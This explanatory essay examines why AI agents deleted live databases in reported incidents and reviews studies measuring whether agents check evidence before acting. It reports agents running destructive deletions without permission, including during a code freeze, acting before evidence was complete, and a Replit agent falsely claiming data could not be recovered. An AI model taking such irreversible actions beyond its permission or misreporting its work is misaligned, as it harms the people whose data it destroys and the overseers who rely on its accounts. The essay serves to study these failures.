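When Crane asked his agent why it had caused the damage, it answered that it had guessed, hadn't verified, hadn't read the documentation and "didn't understand what I was doing before doing it". Crane presents this as a confession, and it reads like a precise description of an agent not checking.

The agent wrote its explanation after it knew the outcome, in reply to an angry customer, which is reason to doubt that the explanation shows insight. Live Science gives a weaker reason, that AI systems generate text from patterns and don't truly understand consequences, which assumes the answer to the question at issue. Lemkin asked the Replit agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze. Almost any model would reply to that accusation with an admission and an apology, whatever had caused the deletion.

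Suppose an observer considers the three explanations equally likely, and suppose an agent would write "I guessed instead of verifying" 80% of the time if it hadn't known, 90% if it hadn't checked and 70% if it hadn't weighed. (These figures are invented.) After reading the apology, the observer should put the chance that it hadn't checked at

0.9 / (0.8 + 0.9 + 0.7) = 37.5%

which is barely above the 33% they started with.

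The details of the apologies give further reasons for caution. "Panicked" describes a human emotion, and nothing in the published record shows that anything like it occurred in the model. In another case, covered in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, the agent deleted a law professor's lecture notes and blamed its "own carelessness". Crane's agent wrote that it had broken every principle it was given, but the rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code. Deleting a volume at Railway isn't a git command, so although the agent may have been right about the spirit of the rule, it admitted to more than the wording supports. The Replit agent explained its failure in the same conversation in which it falsely claimed that the data couldn't be recovered.

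Readers can check some parts of an agent's apology against its trajectory. If the agent writes that it never read the documentation, the trajectory will show whether it made that read call, but it can't confirm that this was why the agent deleted the volume. What the agent wrote and looked up before the command is much better evidence of the cause than anything it wrote afterwards.

### The same situation as a question and as a task

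A direct test starts with several copies of the record as it stood just before the deletion. In one, the testers ask the model what the command would delete, who uses that data and whether any instruction forbids it. In another, they supply the facts about the volume and then ask the same questions. In a third, they let the agent continue its job in a simulation of the system.

An agent doesn't know if it answers wrongly even when given the facts. It isn't checking if it answers correctly only when given the facts and doesn't look them up while working. It isn't weighing if it answers correctly from what is already in the record but deletes the volume anyway. Testers should repeat the test many times, since models don't always respond alike, and include harmless commands, because otherwise a model could pass by calling every deletion dangerous.

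*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this test with SafeActBench, a set of 656 simulated cases in customer service, engineering, law and finance, research, smart homes and healthcare. In one example, a customer wants a refund for a duplicate charge. Before issuing the refund, the agent has to establish that this charge is a duplicate, that it qualifies for a refund, and how much it was for. Reading a matching amount from a different charge doesn't count. A program, not another language model, checks what the agent had established before each action that changes something.

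In some cases the model only has to judge whether a proposed action should go ahead. In others it has to investigate and then take exactly one correct action. The table shows each model in its own company's agent software:

| Model | Proposed actions judged correctly | Single-action tasks completed correctly | Attempts made before the evidence was complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 60% | 39% |
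| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 53% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 97% | 61% | 39% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 92% | 59% | 37% |
| GLM-5.2 | 98% | 32% | 67% |

The first two columns come from different cases, but the gap remained when Lin and colleagues gave three of their set-ups the same cases in both forms. All three judged at least 95% of the actions correctly and completed at most 52% of the tasks.

Nearly all of Claude Opus 5's failures came from acting too early. Whenever it had the evidence first, it took the right action. So these agents mostly know what makes a refund proper and how to issue one, but they often don't check first. The comparison is a little unfair as a measure of not weighing, because the question form doesn't require the model to find anything out. The designers also chose which evidence to require, and a sensible clerk might skip an item or two.

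Another experiment comes closer to testing weighing. Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable in 43 of the single-action cases. The three agents they tested still acted in 47 to 53% of these cases. Of the 66 runs in which an agent acted, 65 included a call to the tool that should have returned the record. The agents had evidently looked for it, though Lin and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove they noticed the record was missing before acting.

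An explicit warning that missing evidence doesn't mean an action is safe had no clear effect. Surprisingly, when the person making the request said that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory, agents acted in only 6 to 10 cases, down from 20 to 23. Perhaps the statement drew attention to the gap, or seemed suspicious because the record wouldn't load. Agents at the airline desk sometimes took a customer's word without checking, so distrust of people can't fully explain the drop.

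### Judging correctly and carrying on

The study that most clearly separates an agent's judgment from its actions used a much less dangerous task. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), agents answered factual questions with a search tool and had eight actions per question. In some runs the tool was broken and returned paragraphs about unrelated subjects. After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether the result was useful. The agent never saw this exchange, so the question couldn't influence its next step.

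The models called the broken tool's results useless 97 to 100% of the time, but most of them then searched again. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents each answered at most 7% of questions. On the rest, they usually searched until they ran out of actions. They missed questions they could have got right, because a model can often answer from its training. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row on 284 questions and answered one of them. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

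Zhang and colleagues tested two possible defences of the agents, that another search might have worked and that nobody had told them their searches were limited. They asked the models to estimate their chances of success if they answered now and if they continued. Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favoured answering at 595 points, but it answered at only 32 of them. When told the limit, the smaller models waited until their last permitted action to answer, whether the limit was eight actions or sixteen.

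Instructing the models to answer after five useless results worked only partly, as did putting a price on each search. Software that counted the results each model judged useless, and forced it to answer after five, worked for every model. With this software, Claude Haiku 4.5's average success rate rose from 50% to 60%. Replit's separation of databases is a similar remedy, because it also doesn't depend on the agent acting on what it can say.

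Most of the models here were small, and Claude Sonnet 5, the strongest, based its decisions to stop partly on the evidence, without help. A pointless search also does very little harm, so an agent that ignores its own judgment there might still follow it before deleting something. This experiment can't show whether it would.

*Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) had already described models that state a correct principle in arithmetic or logic but don't reliably apply it. Zhang calls this a "computational split-brain syndrome" and blames the models' architecture, in which, he argues, separate pathways handle instructions and actions. His description fits the search agents well, but his explanation fits less well, because he attributes the failure to carrying out a computation, whereas the agents in SafeActBench carried out their actions almost perfectly once they had the evidence.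 A fixed architectural limit is also hard to reconcile with the near-perfect scores that language models reached in 2026 on games whose rules they had to discover and apply.

### Tickets to the bullfight

An agent can also foresee an effect but leave it out of its decision because nobody asked it to consider it. A group that campaigns for AI developers to train their models to have compassion for animals built a travel-booking test of this. In each of its twelve scenarios, an enthusiastic customer asks for an experience, such as something authentically Sevillian or a day out for children who love the sea. The agent searches, finds several options and buys tickets. The option that best matches the request always involves what the group regards as harm to animals, such as a bullfight or an orca show, but the agent can choose a harmless alternative, such as a flamenco evening. The testers also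 swapped prices, ratings and the order of the list, so that an agent buying the cheapest or first option wouldn't always choose the harmful one.

All six models bought the harmful ticket in most runs and chose a harmless one in only 31 to 45%. When the testers added a sentence to the instructions asking the agent to consider the welfare of all sentient beings, Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmless choices rose from 33% to 81%, and GPT-5.2's from 45% to 70%. Those of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose by only about five points.

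The added sentence contains no facts about bulls or orcas, so Claude must already have known which attractions the testers meant but not used this knowledge when choosing without it. This is a clear example of not weighing, which the deletion cases don't provide. GPT-4.1 and Gemini changed their choices only slightly, which could mean that they didn't know which attractions harm animals or that they paid little attention to the sentence. Asking them directly would have shown which.

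It is debatable whether the agents did anything wrong. The group wants developers to change how they train models, and it wrote the scenarios and decided which attractions count as harmful. With only twelve scenarios, the exact percentages depend heavily on how the group wrote them. A customer who asks for Seville's most famous traditional spectacle may well want the bullfight, and an agent could have considered the bull and decided that the choice was the customer's. That defence doesn't apply to the deletion cases, because the agents were working for the people who lost their data.

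### Skilled people do this too

Competent engineers also delete live databases, and nobody concludes that they don't understand deletion. Prisma, which makes database tools, admits that when a database got into a state that older versions of its software couldn't handle, the software suggested a command that wipes everything. People ran the command and lost their data, and later their agents did the same. The people in the two main cases also missed consequences. Lemkin didn't know that his test and live data shared one database. Crane kept a key that could delete everything, and Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

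Abdelwahab argues that agents differ from people all the same. A person knows that production and staging mean different things, he writes, and stops and asks for help after a mistake, while an agent tends to keep going. Railway has an interest in this account, since its own software carried out the deletion without asking, and he offers no figures. But his claims suggest what to measure, because the errors of someone who understands consequences should form a pattern:

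- They should become rarer as the stakes rise. An engineer double-checks before touching customers' records and not before clearing a scratch folder.
- They should cluster where attention fails, such as late in a long job or between two nearly identical names. If an agent makes the same mistake in a short, clean record, distraction is a poor excuse for it.
- A reminder should cure them. "This volume holds live bookings" is enough for a person who had lost track.
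- A surprising result should interrupt the work. If customers' bookings start to vanish halfway through a batch of deletions, someone who understands will stop the batch.

The Replit agent breached a freeze for the second time two days after Lemkin reported the first breach. By these standards, the second breach counts against the agent, but less than it would against a person, because the agent may have kept no memory of the first.

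An error count can completely hide the difference. Suppose a company asks for the deletion of 1,000 volumes labelled "staging", and 30 of them hold live customer data. An agent that goes by the label deletes all 1,000 and is wrong 30 times. An engineer who checks what each volume contains, but makes a random slip on 3% of them, is also wrong about 30 times. About 29 of her errors leave an unused volume in place, so she destroys only about one volume of live data, while the agent destroys 30. Testers who want to tell them apart should therefore use many more mislabelled volumes than a real company would have, and give the same set to experienced engineers.
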